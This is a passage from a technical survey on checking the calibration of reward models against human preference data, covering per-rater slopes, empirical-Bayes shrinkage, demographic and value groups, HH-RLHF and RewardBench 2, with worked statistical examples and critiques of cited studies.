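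The third option is to approximate the posterior for the last layer only. With the rest of the network fixed, the model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. Let d be the list of feature differences for a comparison and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. The posterior for the weights is then roughly a normal distribution centred on the fitted values, with covariance

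(Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and I is the identity matrix. The weights are therefore most uncertain for combinations of features that rarely differed between responses in training. The analyst draws new weights for each simulation and recalculates all the margins. Brathwaite used the same kind of approximation for a vehicle-choice model, covering all 21 parameters. In a neural network, however, the approximation leaves out uncertainty about the features, which the earlier layers learned from limited data. It also underestimates the uncertainty if it treats comparisons from the same ranking as independent.

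A sensible first check uses the fitted probabilities, since this requires no further training. If the model passes, allowing for more uncertainty will rarely change the result. If it fails, repeating the check with an ensemble or a last-layer posterior shows whether uncertainty about the parameters could explain the failure. Other explanations, such as hidden context, remain possible even then.

### Checking a model against data or against another model

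Economists and marketing researchers tested choice models by group long before neural reward models existed. Gensch (1985), in *Empirically Testing a Disaggregate Choice Model for Segments*, pointed out that such models assume a reasonably homogeneous population. A textbook by Ben-Akiva and Lerman from the same year described tests that compare predicted and observed choices within market segments. Brathwaite adds simulated ranges to these kinds of tests and graphs the results.

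He applied seven kinds of graph to a well-known model of vehicle choice by Brownstone and Train, using a survey in which 4,654 households each chose among six hypothetical vehicles. The model looked sound by the usual standards: almost all its coefficients were statistically significant, and none had an obviously wrong sign. It also passed the checks on overall fit and on the market share of each fuel type, but the five more detailed kinds of graph all revealed problems. For example, 835 households chose a regular car with running costs of two cents per mile, while fewer did so in 96% of the simulated datasets.

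Brathwaite then let the effects of price and several other variables differ by body type and fuel type. This raised the number of coefficients from 21 to 89 and slightly improved predictions on held-out data. The share of simulated datasets with a count below the real 835 fell from 96% to 86%, and most of the other discrepancies shrank too. If large petrol cars became 20% more expensive, Brownstone and Train's preferred model predicted the largest gains for large petrol trucks, station wagons and vans, while the expanded model predicted them for small electric vans and compact natural gas station wagons. The expanded model used only variables already in the dataset, so explaining these failures did not require a hidden variable.

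The main alternative to such checks is to compare the model with a more general one. Horowitz (1981) evaluated several tests for errors in logit models of travel demand. Two of the most powerful compared logit with a more general model. One used probit, and the other, by McFadden, Tye and Train, used "universal logit", in which the value of one option can depend on the features of the others. Checking the signs and significance of the coefficients was among the least powerful methods.

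Brathwaite objects that both models in such a comparison may be wrong, so one can be preferred only because the other is worse. The comparison may also miss an error that neither model allows for. For reward models, model comparison and posterior predictive checks complement each other. Comparing a common slope with a separate slope for each rater is a sensitive test for differences in consistency, but it would miss a preference like Ana's for longer responses. A posterior predictive check could detect that preference if the pairs were suitably ordered.

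## Checks by annotator

A posterior predictive check can show that raters differ more than chance allows, but not how wrong the model's probabilities are for a particular rater. The natural way to estimate that error is to fit a calibration slope to the rater's own choices. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such slopes to describe how committed annotators are to the task, with a slope of 1 for the ideal annotator and 0 for one who answers at random. That interpretation is too narrow for preference data because, as with infit, a careful rater with unusual tastes can get a similar value to an erratic one.

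### Why raw estimates mislead

Most raters make too few comparisons for a reliable estimate of their mean residual. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs in which the model gives the favourite a probability of about 0.7. The mean residual then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. Even if the model is exactly right for this rater, they could easily choose the favourite 60% or 80% of the time.

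Slopes are just as unstable. If the rater chooses 11 favourites out of 20, the fitted slope is 0.24, and if the rater chooses 17, it is 2.05. Among raters whose true slope is exactly 1, about 22% would have an estimate of 0.24 or lower, or 2.05 or higher. About one in 1,250 of them would choose all 20 favourites, which gives an infinite slope. Sorting raters by raw slope will therefore tend to put those with the fewest comparisons at both ends of the list.

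### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each raw estimate toward the average of all raters, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the sampling variance of the rater's estimate, which falls as the number of comparisons grows. τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters. Analysts can estimate it by subtracting the average V from the variance of the raw slopes. If the raw slopes have a variance of 0.42 and the average V is 0.33, then τ² is 0.09, so the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the result is negative, analysts set τ² to zero, and every rater's estimate becomes the average slope.

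The table applies the formula to two raters who each chose the favourite 55% of the time in pairs where its predicted probability of being chosen was 0.7. The average slope is 1 and τ² is 0.09.

| | 20 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites chosen | 11 | 275 |
| Raw slope | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Standard error if the slope is 1 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Weight on own data (ω) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
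| Shrunk slope | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| New probability of choosing the favourite | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The first rater's choices barely change the prediction, while the second rater's change it a great deal. Under these assumptions, a rater's own data and the average get equal weight when the rater has made about 74 comparisons.

Shrinkage lowers the average error over all raters but raises the error for those whose true slopes are unusual. If the first rater's true slope is 0.24, the shrunk estimate of 0.84 is much worse than the raw one.

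The two-step calculation fails when some raw slopes are infinite. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating all the slopes together, along with their average and spread. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applied a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator to clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare. The aim was to reduce overfitting while preserving the differences between annotators.

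*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives each rater a quality q between 0 and 1 instead of a slope. The rater follows the Bradley–Terry probability p with probability q and tosses a coin otherwise, so the chance of choosing the first response is qp + (1 − q)/2. This differs from a slope mainly at large margins. At a margin of 4, a rater with a slope of 0.5 chooses the higher-scored response 88% of the time, but a rater with a quality of 0.5 chooses it only 74% of the time, because half of that rater's choices are coin tosses at any margin.

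Their model also shrinks its estimates of rater quality toward a Beta prior with parameters α and β, which has the same effect as adding α − 1 informed judgements and β − 1 guesses to each rater's record. Suppose the prior adds eight informed judgements and two guesses, and the model attributes half of a rater's choices to informed judgement. The estimated quality is then (10 + 8)/(20 + 10) = 0.6 for a rater with 20 choices and 258/510, or about 0.51, for a rater with 500.

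Aczel and colleagues designed the method to rank items, such as image compression systems, despite careless raters. It suits preference data less well because a rater's quality cannot fall below 0. A rater who consistently prefers the lower-scored response therefore looks the same as one who guesses, and both have little influence on the ranking.

### Shrinkage on PRISM ratings

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, applies shrinkage to a reward model's scores. The name stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage"; "empirical Bayes" means estimating the average and τ² from the data.

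The data were the slider ratings in PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues recorded as scores from 1 to 100 without showing participants the numbers. Raj trained a reward model based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 21,474 pairs from 1,113 participants. Its pair accuracy was 64.0% on 5,402 pairs from 278 other participants.

Raj then fitted a line from the reward model's scores to the ratings of each of 1,394 raters:

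rating = α_j × score + β_j + error

The slope α_j is the number of rating points that rater j adds for one extra unit of score, and the offset β_j is the rating that rater j gives a response with a score of zero. Raj shrank the slopes and offsets separately because they were almost uncorrelated.

The offsets had an estimated variance of 115.7 between raters, a standard deviation of about 11 points. Individual ratings scattered around the common line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. If each rater's scores are centred on their own average, the offset has a sampling variance of about 23.5²/n after n ratings. Raters in the study gave between 6 and 144 ratings. With 6 ratings, the sampling variance is 92 and the weight on the rater's own offset is 0.56, so a raw offset 20 points above average shrinks to 11 points above average. With 144 ratings, the sampling variance is 3.8 and the weight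 is 0.97, so the same offset shrinks only to 19 points above average.

The table gives the root mean square error on ratings that Raj left out when fitting the lines. It measures the typical size of the errors, giving more weight to large ones.

| Method | Error in rating points | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| No fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One common line | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
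| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last reduction runs from 7.59% to 9.42%. Most of the gain comes from using separate lines. Shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points, but the shrunk line still beat the unshrunk one for 77.3% of raters. In simulations that matched PRISM, estimating the variance between slopes instead of knowing it raised the error in the slopes by only about 0.2%.

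Most of the improvement comes from shrinking the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so it does not depend on the reward model. It arises because some people rate everything higher than others do.

The random split also made the task easier, because ratings from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction fell to 5.88%. On that stricter test, P-GenRM, a method that assigns users to learned prototypes, achieved 8.13%.

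Raj found that shrinkage needs at least five ratings per person to beat the common line, while separate lines without shrinkage need 20 to match it. At around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line. Shrinkage should not do worse on average when the variances are correct, so the sampling variances were probably unreliable for lines fitted to so few points.

Shrinkage increased the error for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28.1%. Some of these increases must be due to chance, since a better line can still do worse on a few held-out ratings. Others may come from raters with truly extreme slopes or offsets, which shrinkage pulls too far toward the average. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when decisions depend on such people. The risk is greatest for groups whose members contributed few ratings, because shrinkage affects them most.

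The method also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. On ratings from the open dataset OASST2, it reduced the error by only 1.21%.

A formula that had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points failed on MultiPref, where it predicted 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. MultiPref's annotators compare responses on a five-point scale, which is closer to pairwise choice than PRISM's ratings are. Raj attributes the error to the formula's assumption that effects are normally distributed, which a five-point scale violates, and suggests a different statistical model for such data. Until such a model has been tried on comparisons, it is unclear whether the PRISM result extends to them.

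Raj also ran tests on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, using its five scored attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as stand-ins for raters. The average error fell by 18.24% with Qwen2.5-7B. When Raj trained other language models to predict coherence, the error on that attribute fell by 42% for one but rose by 171% for Llama-3-8B. These results show that fitted lines can increase error when the underlying scores are poor.

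### What carries over from ratings to choices

A rater's offset cancels when the same rater compares two responses, just as a judge's severity cancels in comparative judgement. The largest part of the improvement on PRISM came from these offsets, so it would not appear in a check of choices. Only the slopes could matter there.

Pair accuracy was 68.34% both with and without the individual lines, because lines with positive slopes don't change the order of the responses. This is higher than the original 64.0%, probably because most of these raters' comparisons were in the reward model's training data.

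The Bradley–Terry loss is more informative because it depends on the size of the margins. Raj reports that the mean loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. However, the median change was close to zero, and a rank-based test detected no typical difference between the methods (p = 0.77). Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with atypical offsets on hard pairs.

That explanation is hard to accept, because offsets cancel in the loss as well. The correlation between offsets and slopes was only 0.09, so there is little sign that raters with atypical offsets also have atypical slopes. The choice of units could matter more. If rating gaps went straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 10 points would become a probability of 0.99995. Confident mistakes would then dominate the average loss, and flatter slopes for a few raters could lower the mean without changing the median. A better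 test would first fit one common slope to the choices, then measure how much separate slopes reduce the loss on new choices.

The same control would help with two other results. In a reinforcement learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. Rescaling every margin by the same factor would also have changed the balance between reward and penalty. Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new language models on them, which raised accuracy on unseen users by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. If the new label simply marks the higher-scoring response, the uncorrected scores would have produced the same labels wherever the slope is positive. The gain could then come from replacing human labels with a reward model's labels rather than from the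 individual lines.

Even the slopes only partly carry over to choices. A rater's slope can be steep because they use the whole slider, which has no effect on their choices. Suppose each rating contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that the rater gives A the higher rating then depends on α_j/σ. With a margin of 1, a rater with a slope of 10 and noise of 10 rates A higher 76% of the time, and so does a rater with a slope of 20 and noise of 20. A rater with a slope of 10 and noise of 20 rates A higher only 64% of the time. The calibration slope for choices measures this ratio, but Raj's method assumes the same noise for everyone, so it cannot recover the ratio.

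People's ratings also sometimes disagree with their own rankings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the original PRISM participants to talk to four language models at once, then both rate and rank them after each conversation. The two methods put the same model first in only 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. An analyst who converts ratings into choices is therefore testing the reward model on somewhat different preferences from those the same people would have expressed by choosing.

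### Demographic groups and individuals

On PRISM, groupings such as age, gender and region do not capture most of the differences between raters, although pooling raters this way gives far more comparisons per group than there are per rater. Raj tested whether six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English) explained the raters' slopes and offsets. After a correction for the number of tests, only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant. It explained 1.8% of the variance. If men and women made up equal halves of the sample, their average offsets would differ by about three rating points. This effect does not affect the calibration of choices, because offsets cancel in comparisons.

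This result is limited because a slope and an offset describe only how strongly a rater's ratings follow the reward model overall. Two religious groups could want opposite answers to questions about faith and still have the same average slope.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied disagreement over individual texts in three datasets where several people judged whether each text was offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

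The researchers also asked language models to predict the labels with and without the annotators' demographic profiles. Prompted models that reasoned about the profile predicted individual labels about as well as they did without it, with a balanced accuracy of 0.588 compared with 0.587. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared them with the average human label, the mean squared error was 0.128 with profiles and 0.191 without them.

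Noise explains how both results can hold. For the average of n people's labels, the expected squared error is the model's own squared error plus σ²/n, where σ² is the variance that demographics cannot explain. If a model is wrong by 0.05 for a group and σ² is 0.21, correcting the model removes 0.0025 from the expected squared error. That is about 1% of the total for one person's label, but more than half for the average of 100 people's labels.

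A residual check by demographic group can detect miscalibration that is too small to help much in predicting what any one member will choose. In 2,000 comparisons with a predicted probability of 0.7, for example, a mean residual of 0.05 is almost five standard errors from zero, which is good evidence that the model is miscalibrated for the group.

Some earlier research made demographics look more useful than they are. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that several studies found that adding demographics improved on text-only models, but never compared this improvement with the one from annotator identifiers alone. A profile that combines age, country, education and religion may match just one person in a dataset. A model can then use the profile as an identifier and learn that person's habits without learning anything about the groups.

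Individual data may not add much either when the aim is to produce better responses. *PRISM-X* compared two tuned language models. One was tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and the other also used a learned representation of each participant. Participants, who did not know which model was which, chose the individually tuned model's first response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. After whole conversations, the two did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. This fits the PRISM ratings, where most of the individual differences were in offsets, which do not affect which response a person likes best. Models given only demographic information in their prompts were rated 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for the individually tuned model. Their responses were also shorter, which seems to explain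 much of the gap between prompting and tuning.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Other research compares reward models with groups' opinions instead of their choices between responses. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to survey questions. Elle converted the scores into shares with a softmax, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to several options, and measured how close these were to the share of each group that gave each answer.

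The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for all respondents together, where 1 is a perfect match. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied less between reward models. On American opinion surveys, the rank correlation between the models' orderings averaged 0.67, and the models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best.

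Reward models can produce the same order of groups even when they favour different answers. Suppose one model gives two answers shares of 0.55 and 0.45, and another gives them 0.45 and 0.55. A group that splits evenly is 0.05 away from both models. A group that splits 80 to 20 in favour of the first answer is 0.25 away from the first model and 0.35 from the second. Both models therefore match the evenly split group better. Reward models with small margins will tend to match the most divided groups, and multiplying the scores by a constant would change the results. Signed residuals for each group would distinguish disagreement about which answer is better from a difference in confidence.

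Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared average reward scores between groups, which is further from measuring calibration. They scored 2,000 academic paper abstracts from each of eight disciplines, which they treated as occupational groups, and the averages differed between disciplines in all eight reward models they tested. However, each abstract was a response to a different prompt, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The models could therefore show these differences and still be perfectly calibrated for every discipline.

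Group labels can also stand in for something else. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of raters and compared the predictions for each pair with and without its rater in the training data. In one dataset, Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The poor results could therefore reflect the recruitment wave as easily as education, and an analyst with only the education column could not tell which.

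### Raters who judge the same prompts

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a rater's residuals reflect both the rater's preferences and the subjects they chose. If a reward model does badly on questions about abortion, raters who ask about abortion will have low slopes even if everyone would have judged those responses the same way. Kirk and colleagues found a few clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. Preferences still differed between people within such clusters, but there were too few clusters for a systematic check.

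*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset collected partly to fill this gap. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At a predicted probability of 0.7, the standard error of an annotator's mean residual is 0.056 with 67 comparisons and 0.105 with 19.

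Shared prompts allow a test that separates disagreement between groups from errors in the reward model. Take two people who judged the same pair and multiply their residuals. Average this product over pairs of people from the same group, then subtract the average over pairs of people from different groups. If two groups choose the first response at rates q₁ and q₂, and both groups count equally, the expected result is

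½[(q₁ − p)² + (q₂ − p)²] − (q₁ − p)(q₂ − p) = ½(q₁ − q₂)²

The model's probability p drops out, so the test works even if the model is badly wrong about the pair. Swapping the responses changes the sign of both residuals but not their product, so the test doesn't depend on the order of the responses. The test also detects groups that disagree in one direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others, which a sum of residuals would miss.

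If the two groups choose the first response at rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the expected difference is 0.02. With five people from each group judging each of 2,582 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.001, but it would be larger if a few annotators judged most of the prompts. Annotators in Community Alignment chose among four responses, so Y would record whether a person chose one particular response, and p would come from the softmax.

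Grouping annotators by country would leave much of the disagreement unexplained. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to choose among responses written to be more traditional or more secular, and to put more weight on security or on self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each combination of these values.

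The responses on offer limit what any check by annotator can find. If both responses in every pair express secular values, religious and secular raters may choose alike, and the model will look calibrated for both. This problem occurs in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from each language model they tested in the usual way, and on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised the share to 60%, and they used this method to generate most of the responses in Community Alignment.

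## Checks by prompt category and judging criterion

An analyst can group comparisons by topic, language, task or judging criterion without knowing who made them. These groups are usually much larger than one annotator's set of comparisons, so their slopes need less shrinkage. A reward model is also more likely to be calibrated for these groups than for individual annotators, because its inputs include the prompt but not the annotator's identity. The prompt may also reveal the judging criterion.

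Evaluations of reward models often report accuracy by category but rarely calibration. *DualEval* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating language models, compared two reward models with people's choices in four domains. The better one predicted 87.5% of 120 choices about maths and 73.9% of 195 choices about coding, a gap of about three standard errors. With 87.5% accuracy on maths, the model would be overconfident if it gave its predicted choices an average probability of 0.95, and underconfident if the average was 0.80.

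*WildReward* measured calibration, but it rescaled every margin in the same way and reported a single error for its whole test set. Uniform rescaling cannot correct categories whose errors run in opposite directions. For example, if the slope were 0.7 for coding and 1.4 for maths, any single factor that improved calibration for one would worsen it for the other.

### Choosing the categories

The analyst should fix the categories before looking at any residuals. With 20 categories, even a perfectly calibrated model has a 61% chance of producing at least one Z beyond ±2. Raising the cutoff to ±3 reduces that chance to about 5%, but only if the analyst chose the 20 categories in advance.

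Defining categories after seeing the residuals can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly gives the favourite a probability of 0.7 in 1,000 comparisons, with 20 comparisons on each of 50 topics. By chance, annotators will choose fewer than the expected 14 favourites in about 20 of the topics. If an analyst merged those topics into a single category of "difficult" prompts, annotators would have chosen the favourite in only about 60% of its comparisons, and Z would be about −4.4, although the model's probabilities are correct for every topic. If the residuals do suggest a new category, the analyst can define it on one half of the data and test it on the other.

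The definition of a category also must not depend on which response annotators chose. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 0.7 probability that the refusal beats the answer in each of 100 pairs. If the analyst labels each pair by its chosen response, the "refusal" category will contain the 70 pairs in which annotators chose the refusal, and their mean residual will be 0.3 when the refusal is treated as the first response. The other 30 pairs will have a mean residual of −0.7. Labelling pairs by their prompts, or by both responses together, avoids this problem.

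Narrow categories can reveal errors that broad ones average out, but checking them takes more data. At a predicted probability of 0.7, an analyst needs about 660 comparisons in a category to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of five percentage points. Checking ten topics in each of five languages would therefore take about 33,000 comparisons across the 50 combinations, or more with a stricter significance cutoff.

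### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset records helpfulness and harmlessness choices in opposite directions. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response when they asked a language model for help, but the more harmful one when they tried to provoke bad behaviour.

When annotators pick the more harmful of two responses, the developer has to reverse their choices before training, because a reward model should favour harmless responses. An analyst who forgot to reverse them when checking the model would find a slope of −1 for harmlessness even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

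Anthropic trained and tested one reward model on helpfulness comparisons alone and another on a mixture of about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The first batch of data was almost evenly split between the two types, but the full mixture was not. For the calibration curves, Anthropic held out 35% of the data instead of its usual 5%. For the mixture, that is about 49,000 comparisons, enough to make sampling error small over most of the curve.

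The mixed model was slightly less well calibrated than the helpfulness model. But the two curves differ in test data as well as training data, so they don't show how the mixed model performed on helpfulness comparisons alone. For example, a slope of 0.95 on helpfulness comparisons and 1.3 on harmlessness comparisons could also produce a pooled curve that looks slightly underconfident.

Conflicting criteria alone would not explain the mixed model's underconfidence, because full training brings the pooled slope on the training data to 1 even when the criteria conflict. Anthropic typically trained its reward models for one pass through the data, which may have left the margins too small, especially if the mixture was harder to learn.

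Anthropic also left out comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. Suppose these near-ties make up a fifth of all comparisons and would split evenly, while people choose the favourite in 75% of the rest. A model trained and tested on the rest would be calibrated at 0.75, but the favourite's win rate over all comparisons would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Leaving out near-ties hides more overconfidence in categories where they are more common.

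In another test, Anthropic kept only the comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as the threshold rose. This could be because good responses are harder to tell apart, because the training data contained fewer of them, or because their scores are closer together. Residuals would account for closer scores, since a smaller margin lowers the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins. If the mean residual stayed near zero with the higher-scoring response listed first, the fall in accuracy would not indicate miscalibration. High-scoring responses deserve a separate check because reinforcement learning moves the language model towards them.

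Siththaranjan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the two criteria differ. The reward model they trained only on harmlessness comparisons predicted choices about helpfulness with 49.5% accuracy, about chance, so its slope on those comparisons was probably close to 0. They also trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. An analyst could likewise separate the two halves of HH-RLHF and fit a calibration slope to each.

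### Groups based on values

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao divide annotations into groups meant to reflect different human values. They form the groups by clustering the reasons annotators give, applying an expert list of values, or using annotators' demographics. For HH-RLHF, they use an existing set of labels.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) created those labels in *Value Imprint*. They drew up seven categories from papers in philosophy and related fields. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand, and a language model trained on their labels classified the whole dataset. People checked 500 of the classifications and judged 84% correct.

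The categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. A request for the nearest flu vaccination counts as "Information Seeking", and a plan to rob a dentist counts as "Duty & Accountability". The chosen and rejected texts have nearly the same mix of labels. For example, 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected ones fall under "Wisdom/Knowledge". The two texts in a pair share the whole conversation up to the last response, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. Because the labels depend little on which text was chosen, they are suitable for checks by topic but are poor evidence of the values that led to the choice.

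The reward model that Parappan and Henao built combines the text with a learned representation of the group, so the same response can have different scores in different groups. It then divides the margin m by a temperature t, which it also learns separately for each group:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/t))

If each comparison belongs to one group, training a group's temperature to convergence makes that group's calibration slope exactly 1 on the training data, just as ordinary training does for the pooled slope. It is therefore more useful to check whether the slope stays close to 1 on new comparisons.

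To measure calibration, they sort each group's predictions into ten bins and fit a straight line to the observed shares. The line should have a slope of 1 and an intercept, which they call the bias, of 0. The table gives their results on HH-RLHF, with the average and standard deviation across the seven groups.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy by group | Slope | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the groups | 0.61 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 1.13 ± 0.15 | −0.07 ± 0.07 |
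| Reads the group's name with the text | 0.61 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 1.20 ± 0.17 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Separate output layer for each group | 0.63 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Group representation and temperature | 0.64 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.03 |

The model that ignores the groups was about equally accurate in all of them, but its calibration slopes varied considerably, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Using a separate output layer or temperature for each group improved calibration, but giving the model the group's name did not.

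However, chance could explain much of the variation. Parappan and Henao used HH-RLHF's published test split, which has about 8,550 comparisons. If the groups have the same shares there as in the whole dataset, the largest has about 2,900 comparisons and the smallest about 150. For a model with 61% accuracy, the standard error of the slope would be roughly 0.07 in the largest group and 0.28 in the smallest. Even if the model were equally well calibrated for all seven groups, their slopes would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, the same as in the table.

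Parappan and Henao tried random groups on two other datasets. On one, the slopes still had a standard deviation of 0.28. For HH-RLHF, an analyst could run a simpler control without training another model, by shuffling the group labels among the test comparisons and recalculating the slopes 1,000 times. If the real slopes varied more than those in 95% of the shuffles, this would be good evidence that calibration differs between the groups.

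The average slope of 1.13 is about two standard errors above 1, so the model that ignores the groups was probably underconfident overall. Multiplying all its margins by a single factor could correct that. It would be fairer to rescale this model first, then measure how much the separate temperatures still improve its predictions.

Parappan and Henao suggest that the first model's slopes vary because it was trained only on majority labels, which suppresses minority views. This explanation is unlikely to hold for HH-RLHF, which records one choice per pair and so has no minority labels to remove.

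### Slopes from a line through bins

The slope of a line through bins is a different measure from the calibration slope, which multiplies the margins. For the overconfident model in the earlier reliability table, a line through the five points has a slope of 0.68, while the calibration slope is 0.49. Both slopes are 1 for a calibrated model, but otherwise their sizes are not comparable.

For paired data, the bias (the line's intercept) usually adds no information beyond the slope. If the two responses are in random order, the line passes close to the point where the prediction and the observed share are both 0.5, so the intercept is about (1 − slope)/2. A slope of 1.13 gives −0.065, which matches the bias of −0.07 in the table, and the last two rows follow the same rule. A non-zero bias in such data therefore doesn't mean that the model underestimates or overestimates outcomes in general.

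An ordinary line through bins also ignores how many comparisons each bin contains. This matters little if the bins are true deciles, with equal numbers of comparisons in each. With bins of equal width, a few choices can change the slope substantially, as in this invented example:

| Average prediction | Comparisons | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 300 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 0.75 |
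| 0.85 | 140 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.80 |

The model's predictions match the annotators' choices exactly in the first four bins. In the last bin, annotators chose the favourite in eight of ten comparisons, while the model predicted 9.5. An unweighted line fitted to the bins has a slope of 0.70, which suggests serious overconfidence, but weighting each bin by its number of comparisons gives 0.96. Fitting a logistic regression to the individual choices also prevents small bins from counting as much as large ones. Averaging the slopes across groups has a similar weakness, because a group with 150 comparisons counts as much as one with 2,900.

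### What the value groups can show

One person may have judged comparisons in all seven value groups, so a difference in slope between two groups doesn't show that two sets of people disagree. Parappan and Henao make a related point in favour of their method, which describes the perspective behind a particular judgement without assigning anyone a fixed set of values.

The value groups probably overlap with Anthropic's two judging criteria as well. Conversations about robbery or slurs are more likely to come from the harmlessness half, and practical questions from the helpfulness half. A low slope for "Duty & Accountability" could therefore reflect the criterion, the topic or both. An analyst could separate the two effects by calculating a slope for each value group within each half, although the smallest groups would have too few comparisons for this.

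Errors in the category labels make real differences between groups harder to find. If a group's true slope is 0.7 but a fifth of its comparisons belong in groups with a slope of 1, its measured slope will be about 0.76. The classifier was least reliable for "Empathy & Helpfulness" and "Well-being/Peace", with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with more than 0.8 for the other five categories. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct.

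A model that is calibrated for one set of groups may not be calibrated for another. Parappan and Henao trained a model on judgements about everyday situations, using three groups formed by clustering the reasons given for those judgements. They then tested it on groups based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The model was well calibrated for values that were common in the data but not for rare ones.

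### Benchmarks with correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark with six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties. The focus category tests whether a reward model can detect responses that are off-topic or don't address the question. Outside the ties category, each prompt has four responses, one of which is correct.

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. They excluded the ties category because it allows several correct answers. For each prompt, they converted the scores of the four responses into the probability that each response is the best. With a softmax, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The formula in their appendix divides each score by the sum of all four, which matches the softmax only if the scores have already been exponentiated.

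They then pooled the probabilities for all four responses and calculated the ECE with ten equal-width bins. Including the three incorrect responses can make the error look smaller. Suppose a model always gives its top-ranked response a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and the top-ranked response is correct 75% of the time. The ECE is 0.22 for the top-ranked responses alone, but 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.75 × 0.073 = 0.11 for all four.

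The reported link between lower ECE and higher accuracy is partly to be expected when models are overconfident. If two models give the response they score higher an average probability of 0.9, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, the more accurate model has the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

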